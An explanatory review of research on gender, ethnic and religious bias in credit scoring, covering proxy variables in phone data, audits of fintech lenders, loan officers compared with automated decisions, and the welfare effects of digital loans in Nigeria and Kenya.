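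With so many borrowers, even a tiny gap is statistically significant, but it has almost no practical importance. These scores are also the lender's predictions, not repayment results. Singhal and ElShazly point out that 25% of women had four or more loans, compared with 22% of men. That may reflect good repayment, or women may have wanted to borrow more often.

Their Mexican evidence has a similar weakness. Women who had held a card from the company Vexi for over four years had an average credit limit of about $350, compared with $320 for men. The survey behind these figures covered only people who still had their cards, so it left out anyone who had defaulted and lost theirs.

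### An audit of an American fintech lender

The most thorough check of a gender-blind lender comes from the United States. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) uses records of 79,251 three-year personal loans that a fintech platform made in 2019, including every variable in the platform's model. The platform made its decisions automatically, without using gender or race. American law stops most lenders from collecting this information, so the researchers estimated the probability of each borrower's gender from their name, and of their race from their name and where they lived.

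They compared profits instead of default rates. The platform charged riskier borrowers a higher interest rate, so if it predicted risk correctly, it should have earned about the same return on safe and risky borrowers, and therefore on groups with different risks. Comparing profits thus avoids most of the problem with averages. But the platform earned a yearly return of 9.1% on loans to women and 8.3% on loans to men. It earned 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Women were paying too much for their risk, while men and Black borrowers were paying comparatively little.

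Coots and colleagues considered two innocent explanations for the higher returns on loans to women. The first was that lenders may want a higher return on riskier loans. This lender did, but men defaulted more often than women, so loans to men should have been more profitable. The second was that men might be better at rejecting poor offers. The researchers estimated the returns if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer, and the gap between women and men remained.

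The most likely cause was the risk model. The platform withheld its scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a gender- and race-blind model on the same variables. It was accurate for men, slightly overestimated women's risk, and clearly underestimated the risk of Black borrowers. The platform's interest rates fit this pattern. Among people who paid the same rate, women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers.

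Adding gender and race made the predictions accurate for every group. The AUC increased only from 0.665 to 0.667, but approvals would rise by 1.5 percentage points for women and fall by 0.5 points for men and 3 points for Black borrowers.

The profit test would not work for a lender like M-Shwari, which charges everyone the same fee. Safe borrowers earn such a lender more than risky ones, so average profits, like default rates, can differ between groups even when the same fair cut-off applies to everyone. Lenders can still compare the default rates of women and men with the same score. Kenyan lenders could do this more precisely than the American researchers because they learn applicants' gender from identity checks.

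The direction of the error may also be the same at other lenders. A gender-blind score overstated women's risk at TymeBank as well, and Coots and colleagues cite a study of American subprime borrowers that found the same. But they warn that the size and direction of the error may differ between products and groups of borrowers. Their test also covers only the price of loans that people received, so a lender that refused women at random and charged the rest fairly would pass it.

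### The case for blindness

A lender allowed to use gender can use it against women. In a market where women default more often, an accurate gender-aware model will approve fewer of them, and Caire and Fernandez Vidal acknowledge that separate cut-offs would not help women there. A lender might also charge women more because they compare fewer offers, a reason unrelated to risk. Higgins wants governments to relax bans on using gender only if lenders build in checks against such misuse.

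Gender-aware lending also refuses some men because they are men. In the TymeBank simulation, separate cut-offs for men and women reduce men's approval rate from 78.9% to 68.7%. If about 16% of the men refused as a result would have defaulted, the lender turns away the other 84% or so, who would have repaid, while approving women with worse gender-blind scores. But a gender-blind lender also refuses some people because of other people's defaults. In the property example, it refuses women with a 14% risk of default because men with the same record have a 30% risk.

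The result for Black borrowers is the hardest one for supporters of awareness. If a lender should use gender because this makes predictions accurate, the same reasoning supports using race, which in the American audit would lower Black borrowers' approval rate by 3 points and raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Someone who supports awareness because it helps a disadvantaged group can reject that outcome, but must then defend using a trait only when it helps that group. Mexico's bank regulator took a step in this direction in 2021, when it began requiring banks to assume a slightly lower default risk on many loans to women when calculating their reserves. An African or Asian lender that considered using ethnicity or region would face the same choice.

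A law can ban lenders from using gender in their decisions without banning them from recording it. MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019) describes how New York's financial regulator investigated the Apple Card after a customer complained that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, replied that it did not consider gender, but this could not show whether its model was accurate for women.

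Kelley and colleagues argue that lenders should at least be able to collect gender to measure discrimination. A lender with this information can also use it in training and leave it out of individual decisions, for example by giving women's and men's records equal weight or by choosing model settings that work well for both. In their simulations, these changes reduced discrimination, with varying losses of accuracy and profit.

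## How phone and transaction data reveal gender, ethnicity and region

A lender that leaves gender out of its model can still treat women and men differently because of their sex. Women and men use phones differently, so a model can learn part of gender's effect from phone records. A proxy is a permitted variable that carries information about a protected attribute, which is a trait such as sex or ethnicity on which law or policy limits discrimination. Ethnicity, religion and region can enter a model in the same way, even if the lender never records them.

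### How a deleted trait comes back

Suppose a lender has made loans to 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 8% of the women and 16% of the men defaulted. Two hundred of the women and 800 of the men make many calls on weekend nights. These callers default exactly as often as other borrowers of the same sex.

A linear regression that includes both gender and night calls correctly puts men's risk 8 percentage points above women's and gives night calls no weight. If the lender removes gender, the regression adds 4.8 points to the predicted risk of anyone who calls at night. This is because 14.4% of the 1,000 night callers defaulted (16 women and 128 men), compared with 9.6% of the other 1,000 borrowers (64 women and 32 men).

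Economists call this omitted-variable bias. Let $\beta$ be the variable's own effect, $\gamma$ the effect of the deleted trait, and $\delta$ the difference in the share of men between people with the habit and people without it. The weight in the shorter regression is

$$b = \beta + \gamma\delta = 0 + 8 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 4.8$$

With a cut-off of 12%, the lender refuses every night caller. It turns away 200 women whose true risk is 8% and approves 200 men whose true risk is 16%.

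Barocas and Selbst (2016) argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that discrimination by machine-learned models is almost always unintentional, which makes it hard to trace or to explain to a court. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that machine learning will almost inevitably find proxies for a forbidden trait if the trait predicts the outcome and no other data measure the reason more directly. Removing an obvious proxy such as a postcode only makes the model rely more on less obvious ones.

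Their argument depends on those two conditions, and neither always holds in lending. If women and men with the same records repay equally often, a proxy for gender doesn't help predict repayment. If men default more because their incomes are less steady, a lender that measures how steady incomes are gains little from data on night calls.

### Telling a proxy from a predictor

Nearly everything in a phone record correlates with sex, region or wealth, so correlation alone cannot show that a variable is a harmful proxy. In *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) points out that there is no obvious level of correlation at which to start worrying.

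Prince and Schwarcz instead ask why the variable is useful. They imagine a life insurer whose model sets higher prices for members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic tests for cancer risk. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the risky genes. It would stop predicting claims if the model included genetic risk, so it is a proxy for genes. It would probably still predict claims if the model included race, so it is not a proxy for race, even though the higher prices fall mostly on African Americans.

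A lender can apply this test to its own records. A second variable could be a low mobile-money balance, which half of the women and half of the men have.

| | Women's default rate | Men's default rate | Default rate without regard to sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls often on weekend nights | 8% | 16% | 14.4% |
| Rarely calls on weekend nights | 8% | 16% | 9.6% |
| Low balance | 12% | 20% | 16% |
| High balance | 4% | 12% | 8% |

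Night calls and a low balance both predict default in the last column. When the lender adds gender to the regression, the weight on night calls falls from 4.8 points to zero, while the weight on a low balance stays at 8. The lender can also check accuracy within each sex. Night calls have an AUC of 0.56 among all borrowers, but only 0.5, no better than guessing, among women and among men. A low balance has an AUC of 0.59 among all borrowers, 0.64 among women and 0.57 among men.

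Many real variables are partly proxies and partly predictors. Deleting gender can also hide a real effect. If 750 women and 250 men had low balances, with the same default rates in each cell of the table, the gender-blind regression would give a low balance a weight of 4 points instead of 8.

The tests fail where the groups do not overlap. If almost everyone in a district belongs to one ethnic group, a regression cannot separate the effect of living there from the effect of belonging to that group.

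Prince and Schwarcz's proposals include a statistical remedy, for which they cite work by Pope and Sydnor. The lender trains the model with the protected trait included, so that the other variables get their proper weights, and then scores everyone as if they had the same value of the trait. In the example, night calls lose their weight and a low balance keeps its 8 points. But the model now predicts a 16% risk for a woman with a low balance, when her true risk is 12%. Including night calls had lowered women's predicted risk, because in this example women repay better and fewer of them call at night. Where women are the safer borrowers, removing proxies for gender can reduce their access to loans.

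### Guessing gender from call records

In *Improving official statistics in emerging markets using machine learning*, Jahani, Sundsøy and colleagues (2017) tested how well phone records predict gender. They calculated more than 1,400 indicators from three months of call and text records in a South Asian country, and trained their models on 10,000 people whose sex was known from phone surveys. The most useful single indicator was the share of a customer's weekend-night calls that they had made rather than received, which was typically 22% for women and 48% for men.

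The best model predicted gender correctly for 74.5% of people, but always guessing "man" would have been right 71% of the time, because only 29% of the customers were women. The separate rates for women and men are more informative. The model correctly identified 67.2% of women and 76.4% of men, while random guessing would identify half of each.

In the formula above, a proxy with these error rates has a $\delta$ of about 0.39. A gender-blind lender with the same records could therefore recover roughly 3 points of an 8-point difference in risk between women and men, but only if gender still predicted repayment after accounting for everything else in the model.

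*Predicting customer's gender and age depending on mobile phone data* (Al-Zuabi, Jafar and Aljoumaa, 2019) predicted gender with 85.6% accuracy in a Syrian sample of 18,000 people, 64% of whom were men. The data also included the information services each customer subscribed to, such as sport or horoscopes. *Modeling the Temporal Nature of Human Behavior for Demographics Prediction* (2015) used only the timing of calls and texts, and was 79% accurate according to Al-Zuabi and colleagues.

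Some of these patterns do not hold in every country. Jahani and colleagues describe a study of Rwanda in which Blumenstock found that women's and men's phone use differed mainly for economic reasons, so that it predicted gender poorly. Only the caller pays for a call, and Rwandan women mostly received calls during the day. In Rwanda, a low share of outgoing calls may indicate a tight budget at least as much as it indicates that the user is a woman, and a tight budget can predict default within each sex. A lender would have to run the tests on its own market to find out what a low share indicates there.

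Some women have no phone records. According to *Gender & Consumer Protection Learning Agenda* (Perlik, Blackmon and Adams, 2025), women in low- and middle-income countries are 7% less likely than men to own a phone, though the gap varies a lot between countries. When a woman borrows a relative's phone, its records partly describe someone else. Al-Zuabi and colleagues ignored the gender in the Syrian company's contracts because the person who uses a line is sometimes not its owner. A lender that takes identity details from SIM registration, as M-Shwari's bank does, may therefore record the wrong sex for some customers.

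### Information that a model could use, and information it does use

Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, trained models to predict customers' gender from the other variables in 30,000 Taiwanese credit card records. The best model had an AUC of 0.65 and relied most on age and marital status. Among the financial variables, the credit limit and the latest bill were the most predictive.

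The default models nevertheless came close to the ideal on three standard fairness measures, including demographic parity. Navya and colleagues conclude that ordinary audits miss a hidden bias. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because a model can have access to information about gender without treating women worse, and a guess with an AUC of 0.65 is often wrong. Poor calibration within groups would be evidence of harm, but they did not report on it. The default models were also weak, with an accuracy of 76 to 78%, when predicting that every customer would repay would have been right about three quarters of the time.

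The best evidence on how much models gain by inferring group membership comes from American mortgages. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020) compared conventional regressions with a random forest on 9.4 million loans made between 2009 and 2013. The random forest could predict default better because it can follow curved relationships, such as risk that rises steeply below a certain income. It can also infer an applicant's race from combinations of other facts, which they call triangulation.

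To separate the two, they added race to each model and measured the change.

| Model | AUC without race | AUC with race |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional regression, with income, credit score and the loan's share of the home's value in bands | 0.8569 | 0.8573 |
| Random forest | 0.8634 | 0.8641 |

Adding race before the machine learning accounted for about 6% of the total gain in accuracy, and adding it afterwards accounted for about 10%. Most of the rest came from the model's flexibility. The other variables predicted which borrowers were Black or Hispanic with an AUC of about 0.75, so information about race was available to the model but contributed little to its accuracy.

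In a simulated market, a random forest raised the approval rate of Black applicants from 77.7% to 79.3%, but it also raised their average interest rate by about 0.04 percentage points and lowered the average rate for Asian and White borrowers. A lender that removed every proxy could still find that a more accurate model leads to higher rates for one group.

The 6 to 10% may not apply to lenders whose borrowers have thin credit files. American mortgage lenders have credit scores, which measure past repayment directly, so race adds little information. A phone lender knows much less about repayment, so group membership could add more.

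### Names, languages and places in Kenya, Nigeria and India

Lenders often record gender. Ethnicity and religion are harder than gender to keep out of the data because a name can reveal them. In Kenya, Otieno is usually a Luo name, Kamau a Kikuyu one and Mutua a Kamba one. Many Nigerian names are recognisably Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo. Indian names often indicate religion and sometimes caste.

A lender that ignores an applicant's name may still see the names of people they know. Kelly and Mirpourian (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias, Financial Inclusion, and Gender*, examined the permissions requested by 16 large lending apps in December 2020, including Branch, Tala and KCB M-PESA. Some of these apps could collect data including contact lists, text messages, call logs and precise location. Google has since barred personal loan apps in its store from reading contacts and precise location. But M-PESA's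 text alerts name the other party to each transfer, so a lender that reconstructs a customer's transactions from them gets a partial list of the customer's relatives and friends. Payments to a church or mosque can show religion, and the language of the messages can show where a family comes from.

A model can combine weak signs of ethnicity into a strong one, even if its data does not include ethnicity. Suppose a community makes up 200 of 1,000 applicants. Of its members, 70% have a surname typical of the community and 50% live in its home region, compared with 5% and 10% of other applicants. If surname and residence are unrelated within each group, 70 members and 4 other applicants have both the surname and the address, so about 95% of the applicants with both belong to the community.

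Region can predict default for reasons unrelated to ethnicity, such as a drought that leaves farmers unable to repay. But location is a crude measure of a household's means. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (2026) compared models in four countries, including Malawi, and found that those using all types of phone data predicted household assets much better than those using location alone. A lender with individual records therefore has less reason to lower the scores of everyone in a district, provided that it tests whether location still improves its predictions.

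No well-known published audit of a working phone lender in Kenya, Nigeria or India tests for ethnic or religious disparities. The tests on lenders' records in Mexico, Zambia and South Africa covered only gender. Perlik and colleagues reviewed research on women and digital finance, mostly from 2014 to 2024, and found only a handful of sources on whether alternative scoring reduces or reproduces bias, with conflicting findings. The signs described here show that a model could sort people by ethnicity, but nobody outside the lenders knows how often this happens.

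### Measuring a gap when nobody recorded the trait

To compare approval rates between ethnic groups, an auditor can guess applicants' ethnicity from their names and addresses. American regulators do this in small-business lending with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines surname and address much as in the example above. Coots and colleagues also guessed the race and gender of borrowers in their audit of an American lender.

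Guessing who belongs to a group usually makes a gap in approval rates look smaller. Suppose the lender in the example approves 40% of the community and 60% of everyone else, a gap of 20 points. The auditor counts all 180 people with the typical surname as members, but only 140 of them are, and another 60 members have other surnames. The approval rate is 44% among the 180 and 59% among the rest, so the auditor reports a gap of 14 points.

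Let $m$ be the share of presumed members who really are members and $n$ the share of presumed non-members who really are not. If the mistakes are unrelated to approval within each group, then

$$\text{measured gap} = (m + n - 1) \times \text{true gap}$$

Here $m$ is 0.78 and $n$ is 0.93, so the measured gap is 70% of the true one. For gender guessed from the South Asian call records, the measured gap is 39% of the true one, so a true gap of 10 points would be measured as about 4 points.

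In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues found the same effect in American small-business lending, where errors in the standard method reduced measured racial gaps in approval by 43%. The understatement was larger for traditional lenders than for fintech companies.

An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for them. Jahani and colleagues did this for the share of women in a group:

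$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{guessed share} - f}{t - f}$$

Here $t$ is the share of women the model classifies correctly and $f$ is the share of men it misclassifies as women. In their data, $t$ is 67.2% and $f$ is 23.6%, so a guessed share of 36.2% gives a true share of 29%. Their best models estimated the share of women in test groups with an average error of about 1.2 percentage points. A random forest was off by 12 points because it made more mistakes on new people than on its training data, so the correction was too small.

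Even when the correction works, dividing by 0.39 also magnifies the random error in the estimate, so the auditor needs about six times as many applicants to get the same precision as with recorded gender.

An auditor's estimate of the approval gap can also be badly wrong if the auditor guesses gender from the same data the lender's model uses. Suppose a lender approves 50% of people whose calling pattern looks female and 60% of those whose pattern looks male, whatever their actual sex. With the South Asian error rates, it approves 53.3% of women and 57.6% of men, a gap of about 4 points. An auditor who guesses gender from the same calls finds a gap of 10 points, and dividing by 0.39 to correct for wrong guesses raises it to 26. The guess should therefore use information that the lender's model does not, such as first names.

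Asking people is more reliable than inferring these traits from their data. Kenyan lenders already learn gender from identity checks, so they need a survey only for ethnicity or religion, which the law may treat as sensitive data. The survey has to include refused applicants, and someone other than the lender should probably run it, since applicants may fear that their answers will affect their loans. If 1,000 randomly chosen applicants answered and 200 belonged to the minority, the survey could measure a gap in approval rates to within about 8 percentage points. Measuring it to within 4 points would take about 4,000 answers.

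## Algorithms compared with loan officers

A scoring model that is unfair to women may still treat them better than the loan officer it replaces. Officers' biases are hard to find in a lender's records, which do not show what an officer would have decided if the same applicant had been a man. So researchers have sent officers equivalent applications from women and men and compared their decisions.

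### Loan officers in Chile and Turkey

For *Bad Taste* (2020), Montoya, Parrado and colleagues recruited 404 real people in Chile, mostly young professionals, because banks there check identities with credit bureaus and invented applicants would not work. The women and men had similar incomes, education, debts and credit histories. Each participant emailed four loan requests to randomly chosen loan officers, using a set wording and random amounts from $1,500 to $13,500. Participants could answer an officer's questions but could not negotiate.

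The 629 officers worked at nine banks and approved 31% of the requests. Women's approval rate was 6.4 percentage points, or 18%, lower than men's. According to Montoya and colleagues, this gap is as large as the one between borrowers in the fourth and seventh income deciles.

Most of the gap came from officers who had shown a preference for male clients in a survey before the experiment. They approved women's requests 54% less often than men's, while the other officers treated the two alike, which suggests taste-based discrimination. Half of the officers had read a paragraph explaining that women repay better than men. Montoya, Parrado and colleagues (2026) report in the published version of the study that biased officers in Chile updated their beliefs but discriminated as much as before. A bank that wanted to remove the bias would therefore probably have to limit what those officers decide.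 The employers in Bohren and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, changed their wage offers when they learned the true averages.

The Chilean regulator's records of every instalment loan request from 2013 to 2016 show that women and men with similar characteristics had about the same chance of approval. Montoya and colleagues point out that these records do not show how banks assign requests to officers or which officers are biased. The experiment is a better test of officers because requests were assigned to them at random. But its participants knew the study was about gender, and more than 90% were not clients of the banks they wrote to, so the result may not hold for older or existing customers.

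In Turkey, the bias affected the terms of the loan. In *Discriminatory Lending*, Brock and De Haas (2021) asked 334 employees of a large bank to review applications drawn from 100 that the bank had received from small businesses some years earlier. The researchers put a randomly chosen female or male name on each application, and the employees could win prizes for good decisions. The employees rejected nearly 40% of the applications, with no higher rate for female names than for male names. The margin of error was about ±5 percentage points, so the researchers would probably have detected a gap as large as the one in Chile.

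The employees were 26% (about 6 percentage points) more likely to demand a guarantor on applications they approved when the name was a woman's. A guarantor must repay the loan if the borrower does not. A woman who cannot find one gets no loan, even though the bank's records show an approval.

Brock and De Haas also knew how the real loans had turned out.

| Outcome of the real loan | Guarantor demanded when the name was a man's | Guarantor demanded when the name was a woman's |
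|---|---|---|
| Borrower repaid | 20% | 30% |
| Borrower defaulted | 29% | no clear difference from men |

The employees recognised which men were good risks and treated them more leniently, but did not do the same for women. The bias was strongest among younger and less experienced employees, and among those who associated careers with men in a word-sorting test. Female employees were as biased as male ones, so hiring more women would not have solved the problem at this bank.

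### Automatic approval in Peru

In the World Bank study *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?*, Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega (2026) tested what happens when a bank takes some loan decisions away from its officers. One of Peru's five largest commercial banks wanted to lend more to small firms. Between March 2012 and August 2013, 1,883 firms applied for working capital loans, and about half of the applicants were women. Each owner used a tablet to answer questions about personality, intelligence and honesty, and a program turned the answers into a score.

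The bank automatically offered a loan to everyone above a fixed cut-off score and tied the size of the loan to the score. Below the cut-off, a loan officer visited the firm, checked the owner's credit bureau score and decided whether to lend. As with M-Shwari, applicants just above and just below the cut-off are much alike, so a sudden change in outcomes there probably comes from the switch between automatic offers and officers' decisions. Arraiz and colleagues compared women and men on each side, using only applicants within about 8 to 16 points of the cut-off.

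| | Men just below the line | Women just below | Men just above | Women just above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank offered a loan | 80% | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Took a new loan from any lender within six months | 48% | 28% | 54% | 55% |
| Had overdue debt two years later | 12% | 5% | 7% | 1% |

Below the line, officers offered women loans about as often as men, but women took new loans much less often. Arraiz and colleagues report this gap as 18% after adjusting for differences such as age and sales, but it is 18 percentage points, which means women were nearly 40% less likely than men to borrow. They also report that women's loans were 61% smaller. That figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of loan size, where the coefficient of −0.606 means loans about 45% smaller ($1 - e^{-0.606} = 0.45$) and is significant only at the 10% level.

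Above the line, the gap in borrowing disappeared. Women's loans were still an estimated 19% or so smaller than men's, but the difference was no longer significant. The study had only 187 borrowers on both sides of the line combined, too few to show that this gap was zero or even smaller than the one below the line. Default did not rise with automatic approval for women or men.

The researchers' explanation is that officers offered women worse terms, so fewer women accepted. The Turkish result makes this plausible, but the data do not include the terms of the offers. The data cover loans from any lender, since the bank's approval also helped applicants borrow elsewhere. Only 304 firms took a loan from the bank itself. Among the 60 of the bank's own loans near the line, the gap in loan size was in the same direction but was not significant.

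The officers may also have been unusually biased. Women below the line had borrowed as often as men in the months before they applied, mostly from other lenders. The bank was new to small firms, and Arraiz and colleagues suggest that its officers lacked experience, which would fit the evidence from Turkey.

Above the line, women and men with the same score are treated equally largely because the rule gives everyone with that score the same offer. The rule does not guarantee that the score itself is fair to women. Just above the line, women and men borrowed equally often, but about 1% of the women and 7% of the men had overdue debt two years later. This suggests that the score may have overstated women's risk, much as TymeBank's did in South Africa. The evidence is thin, since the percentages probably represent only about ten people with overdue debt above the line.

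The bank used the score only to approve people. A loan officer could still approve anyone who scored too low, so the pilot could increase the number of loans but not reduce it. A digital lender like M-Shwari also uses its score to refuse people, and the Peruvian study does not show how women would fare there.

### Religion and caste in India

The best evidence on bias by religion and caste comes from India. *How Costly Are Cultural Biases?* (D'Acunto, Jain and colleagues, 2022) studied Faircent, a platform where individuals lend their own money to strangers. (Jain works for the platform.) Lenders first chose borrowers themselves. Later they could use an automated tool that suggested borrowers, and they could override it.

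Without the tool, Hindu lenders favoured Hindu borrowers and Muslim lenders favoured Muslims. With the tool, both lent to Hindus and Muslims in the proportions in which they appeared on the platform. The biased lenders had accepted riskier borrowers from their own religion, and those loans had default rates 8% higher and returns up to 7.3 percentage points lower.

Lenders of all castes had also lent less to Shudras, a low-caste group, even when the lenders were Shudras themselves. The platform did not state anyone's caste, and the bias nearly disappeared for borrowers whose caste was hard to guess from their name, occupation and home.

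Few lenders overrode the tool. D'Acunto and colleagues conclude that mistaken beliefs explain the bias better than dislike, because people who disliked a group would have refused to lend to it. Some lenders may also have accepted the tool's suggestions because that took less effort than replacing them. In Chile, officers who learned that their beliefs were wrong did not change their decisions, so the two studies point to different causes. A lender would need to know which cause applies before choosing between training and automation.

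The tool removed the bias because it picks borrowers at random within each level of risk and uses no information on religion or caste, as D'Acunto, Ghosh and Rossi explain in slides on the study. The platform decides who may apply and which level they belong to, and the researchers accept that this earlier screening may involve statistical discrimination. The study therefore compares biased human choices with neutral draws from a list that the platform had already screened.

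*Fintech for the Poor* (Tantri, 2021) compared a machine-learning model with loan officers at an Indian bank. The model could lend 60% more than the officers at the same rate of late payment, or reduce late payment by 33% at the same approval rate. Tantri also found that the gain remained when the model was prevented from discriminating against disadvantaged social classes.

Tantri addressed the problem of selective labels by using the way incentives make the same loan officer more lenient at some times of the month than at others. In an invented example, an officer approves 80 of every 100 applicants in a lenient week and 60 in a strict one, and 5 of the 60 default. A researcher can remove the 20 loans that the model ranks as riskiest from the lenient week's 80. If fewer than 5 of the remaining 60 default, the model has chosen better than the officer at the same approval rate. The method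 provides no information about people whom officers refuse even in lenient weeks.

### What officers know that a model does not

Officers can also have useful information. Fisman, Paravisini and Vig (2016), in *Cultural Proximity and Loan Outcomes*, studied an Indian bank that rotates its officers, so borrowers don't choose whether their officer shares their religion or caste. Borrowers with an officer from their own group received more credit and defaulted less. The researchers say in VoxDev's *Does your cultural background affect your credit profile?* that they had expected to find discrimination out of distaste, and that the benefits of a shared background outweighed its effect on default.

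In the Faircent study, by contrast, lending within one's own group led to more defaults. A loan officer deals with the borrower, may speak the same language, and can find out things that aren't on any form. Faircent's lenders never meet their borrowers, who mostly live in other states, and the platform collects the repayments. Shared religion gave these lenders no information about borrowers, so its only effect was favouritism.

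A bank therefore loses more knowledge by replacing a loan officer with a model where the officer knows the applicants well. The change may also be fairer, because informed officers mainly help their own group, and groups with few officers in the bank get less of that help. Phone lenders in Kenya rarely use officers, so they have little such knowledge to lose.

### Learning from decisions or from repayment

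Arraiz and colleagues suggest that the Peruvian score showed less bias than loan officers because it did not learn from the bank's past data. The Entrepreneurial Finance Lab had built that version from 920 tests in Africa, using the answers of people who had defaulted or repaid and of business owners with high or low profits, so it could not copy the habits of Peruvian loan officers.

A model trained to predict loan officers' approvals will copy their bias and can make it worse, even if the lender doesn't intend this. Suppose a bank's officers approve 35% of men and 29% of women with the same records. A model trained on those records and gender will give each of these men a 35% chance of approval and each of the women 29%. If the bank then approves everyone with a predicted chance above 32%, it will approve all of the men and none of the women.

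Training on repayment avoids this problem only if the officers' choices did not depend on information missing from the data. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men own shops and have identical records. In each group, 500 shops are well run, with a 5% default rate, and 500 are badly run, with a 25% default rate. Officers can see the difference when they visit. They lend to all the men but only to the women with well-run shops.

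| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| True default rate of all applicants | 15% | 15% |
| Share approved by officers | 100% | 50% |
| Default rate among those approved | 15% | 5% |

Women and men in this example are equally risky, but a model trained on these decisions rates women as worse applicants than men, while a model trained on repayment rates them as a third as likely to default. With a 10% cut-off for predicted default, the second model approves every woman and refuses every man. If officers had instead refused half of the women for reasons unrelated to their shops, the women they approved would have defaulted at 15%, and a model trained on repayment would have removed the bias entirely. The lender can find out which case it is in by lending to a random sample of the refused women.

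Loan terms can also distort repayment data. If officers demand guarantors from women more often than from men, as in Turkey, and guarantors push borrowers to repay, women will have better repayment records than they would without guarantors. A phone lender that trained its model on those records but required no guarantors would underestimate women's risk.

### Bias in prices

Automation may also leave bias unrelated to risk in place. In the United States, government-backed companies buy many mortgages and take over the default risk at a price based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan. For borrowers with the same score and loan size, lenders pay the same price to transfer this risk, so differences in interest rates don't reflect it. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) used this pricing to measure discrimination and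 found that Latino and Black borrowers paid higher interest rates than others with equivalent risk. It estimated that this cost minority borrowers, including those with government-insured loans, over $450 million a year.

Fintech lenders, which rely on algorithms, had interest-rate gaps between groups similar to those of other lenders on mortgages bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Their gaps were smaller on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. In an earlier version of the study, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) estimated the gap at 0.079 percentage points on home-purchase loans, or about $160 a year on a $200,000 mortgage. They suggested that algorithms may charge more where there is less competition, or to people who compare fewer offers. An algorithm can do this without prejudice, so replacing loan officers does not prevent it.

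Other American studies have found that automation reduces racial gaps, including one of loan approvals by Howell and colleagues (2024), which Arraiz and colleagues cite. The findings are compatible, because a lender can stop officers from refusing people unfairly and still charge some groups more. *On Fintech and Financial Inclusion* (2019) raises a related worry, that big data may reduce prejudice in lending but weaken existing policies that protect minorities. For example, a rule that hides an applicant's ethnicity restricts an officer with a short form more than a model with hundreds of variables.

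## What happens to people lent money they would have been refused

Demographic parity and equal opportunity both count approvals, so under either measure an extra loan counts as good for the person who gets it. Liu and colleagues showed in a simulation that lending too freely to a group can hurt the people it is supposed to help, but they had to assume how a loan affects a borrower. To measure the effect, researchers need two groups of people who differ only in whether a lender approved them. Random approval creates such groups, and a cut-off like M-Shwari's nearly does.

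### Random approval in Nigeria

In *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues report a randomised trial with a Nigerian lender that scores applicants using their smartphone data. The figures here come from their earlier working paper, *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022).

Between August 2019 and February 2020, the lender enrolled 46,937 new applicants in the trial. It approved half of them regardless of their score, unless it suspected fraud, and required the other half to pass the usual cut-off. It also set each person's first loan limit at random, from about $3 to $36. The loans cost 15 to 22% a month and were usually due after 28 days. The lender charged no late fee, but anyone who defaulted could not borrow again.

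The researchers surveyed 1,618 applicants by phone about three months after they applied. Three quarters were men, their average age was 30, and a third lived in Lagos. Among applicants below the cut-off, approval raised borrowing from the lender by about $30 and reduced borrowing from friends and family. It also raised subjective well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The well-being measure combines a question about life satisfaction with a standard nine-question depression test, and most of the gain came from the depression test. Larger first loans had no significant effect.

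Income, spending, resilience to emergencies and women's empowerment did not change significantly. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that they can rule out large effects on these outcomes in either direction. That is reasonable for resilience but too strong for spending, where the margin of error for people below the cut-off includes a fall of about two fifths and a rise of about two thirds. The margins are wide because random approval changed the lending decision only for people the score would have refused, and the published standard errors suggest there were only 250 to 300 of them among the 1,618.

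The gain in well-being is surprisingly large for the amount borrowed. Cash-transfer programmes that Björkegren and colleagues cite raised mental health by about 0.1 standard deviations, with payments about eleven times as large as the extra borrowing in Nigeria. One possible reason is that people had not yet repaid 46% of their credit when surveyed, so many had spent the money without yet feeling the strain of repaying it. Another is that approval itself matters more than the sum, which would explain why larger loans added nothing. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that people feel more secure when they expect to be able to borrow again.

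The sample may also have distorted the result. The researchers left out people who never received a credit score, who were 288 of the 922 surveyed in the automatically approved group but only 151 of the 1,135 in the other. They reweighted the remaining answers, and the two groups were similar in age, education and household size, but the groups may still have differed in ways the survey did not record.

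In the whole sample, 7% of loans ended in default and 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once. The working paper does not give separate figures for people the score would have refused, so it does not show how many of them were good customers.

### People near the cut-off in Kenya and Malawi

A cut-off study measures how a loan affects people the lender only just approves. Such a study is useful for judging a modest fairness constraint, because a lender that loosened its cut-off slightly for women would start lending to women just below the old cut-off.

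Bharadwaj and colleagues surveyed 4,136 M-Shwari customers in Kenya between September 2016 and January 2017. All had opened accounts in early 2015 and had scores near the cut-off. Over the first 18 months, customers just above the cut-off were 24 percentage points more likely than those just below it to have taken an M-Shwari loan, and they borrowed nearly KSh 1,000 (about US$10) more.

About 90% of the households had recently suffered a shock such as an illness, a lost job or a drought. Among those that had, 68% of households below the cut-off had gone without something as a result. The share was 6.3 percentage points lower above the cut-off, with a margin of error from about 0.4 to 12 points. Households above the cut-off were also somewhat more likely to spend money on education. Savings, assets and total consumption did not change.

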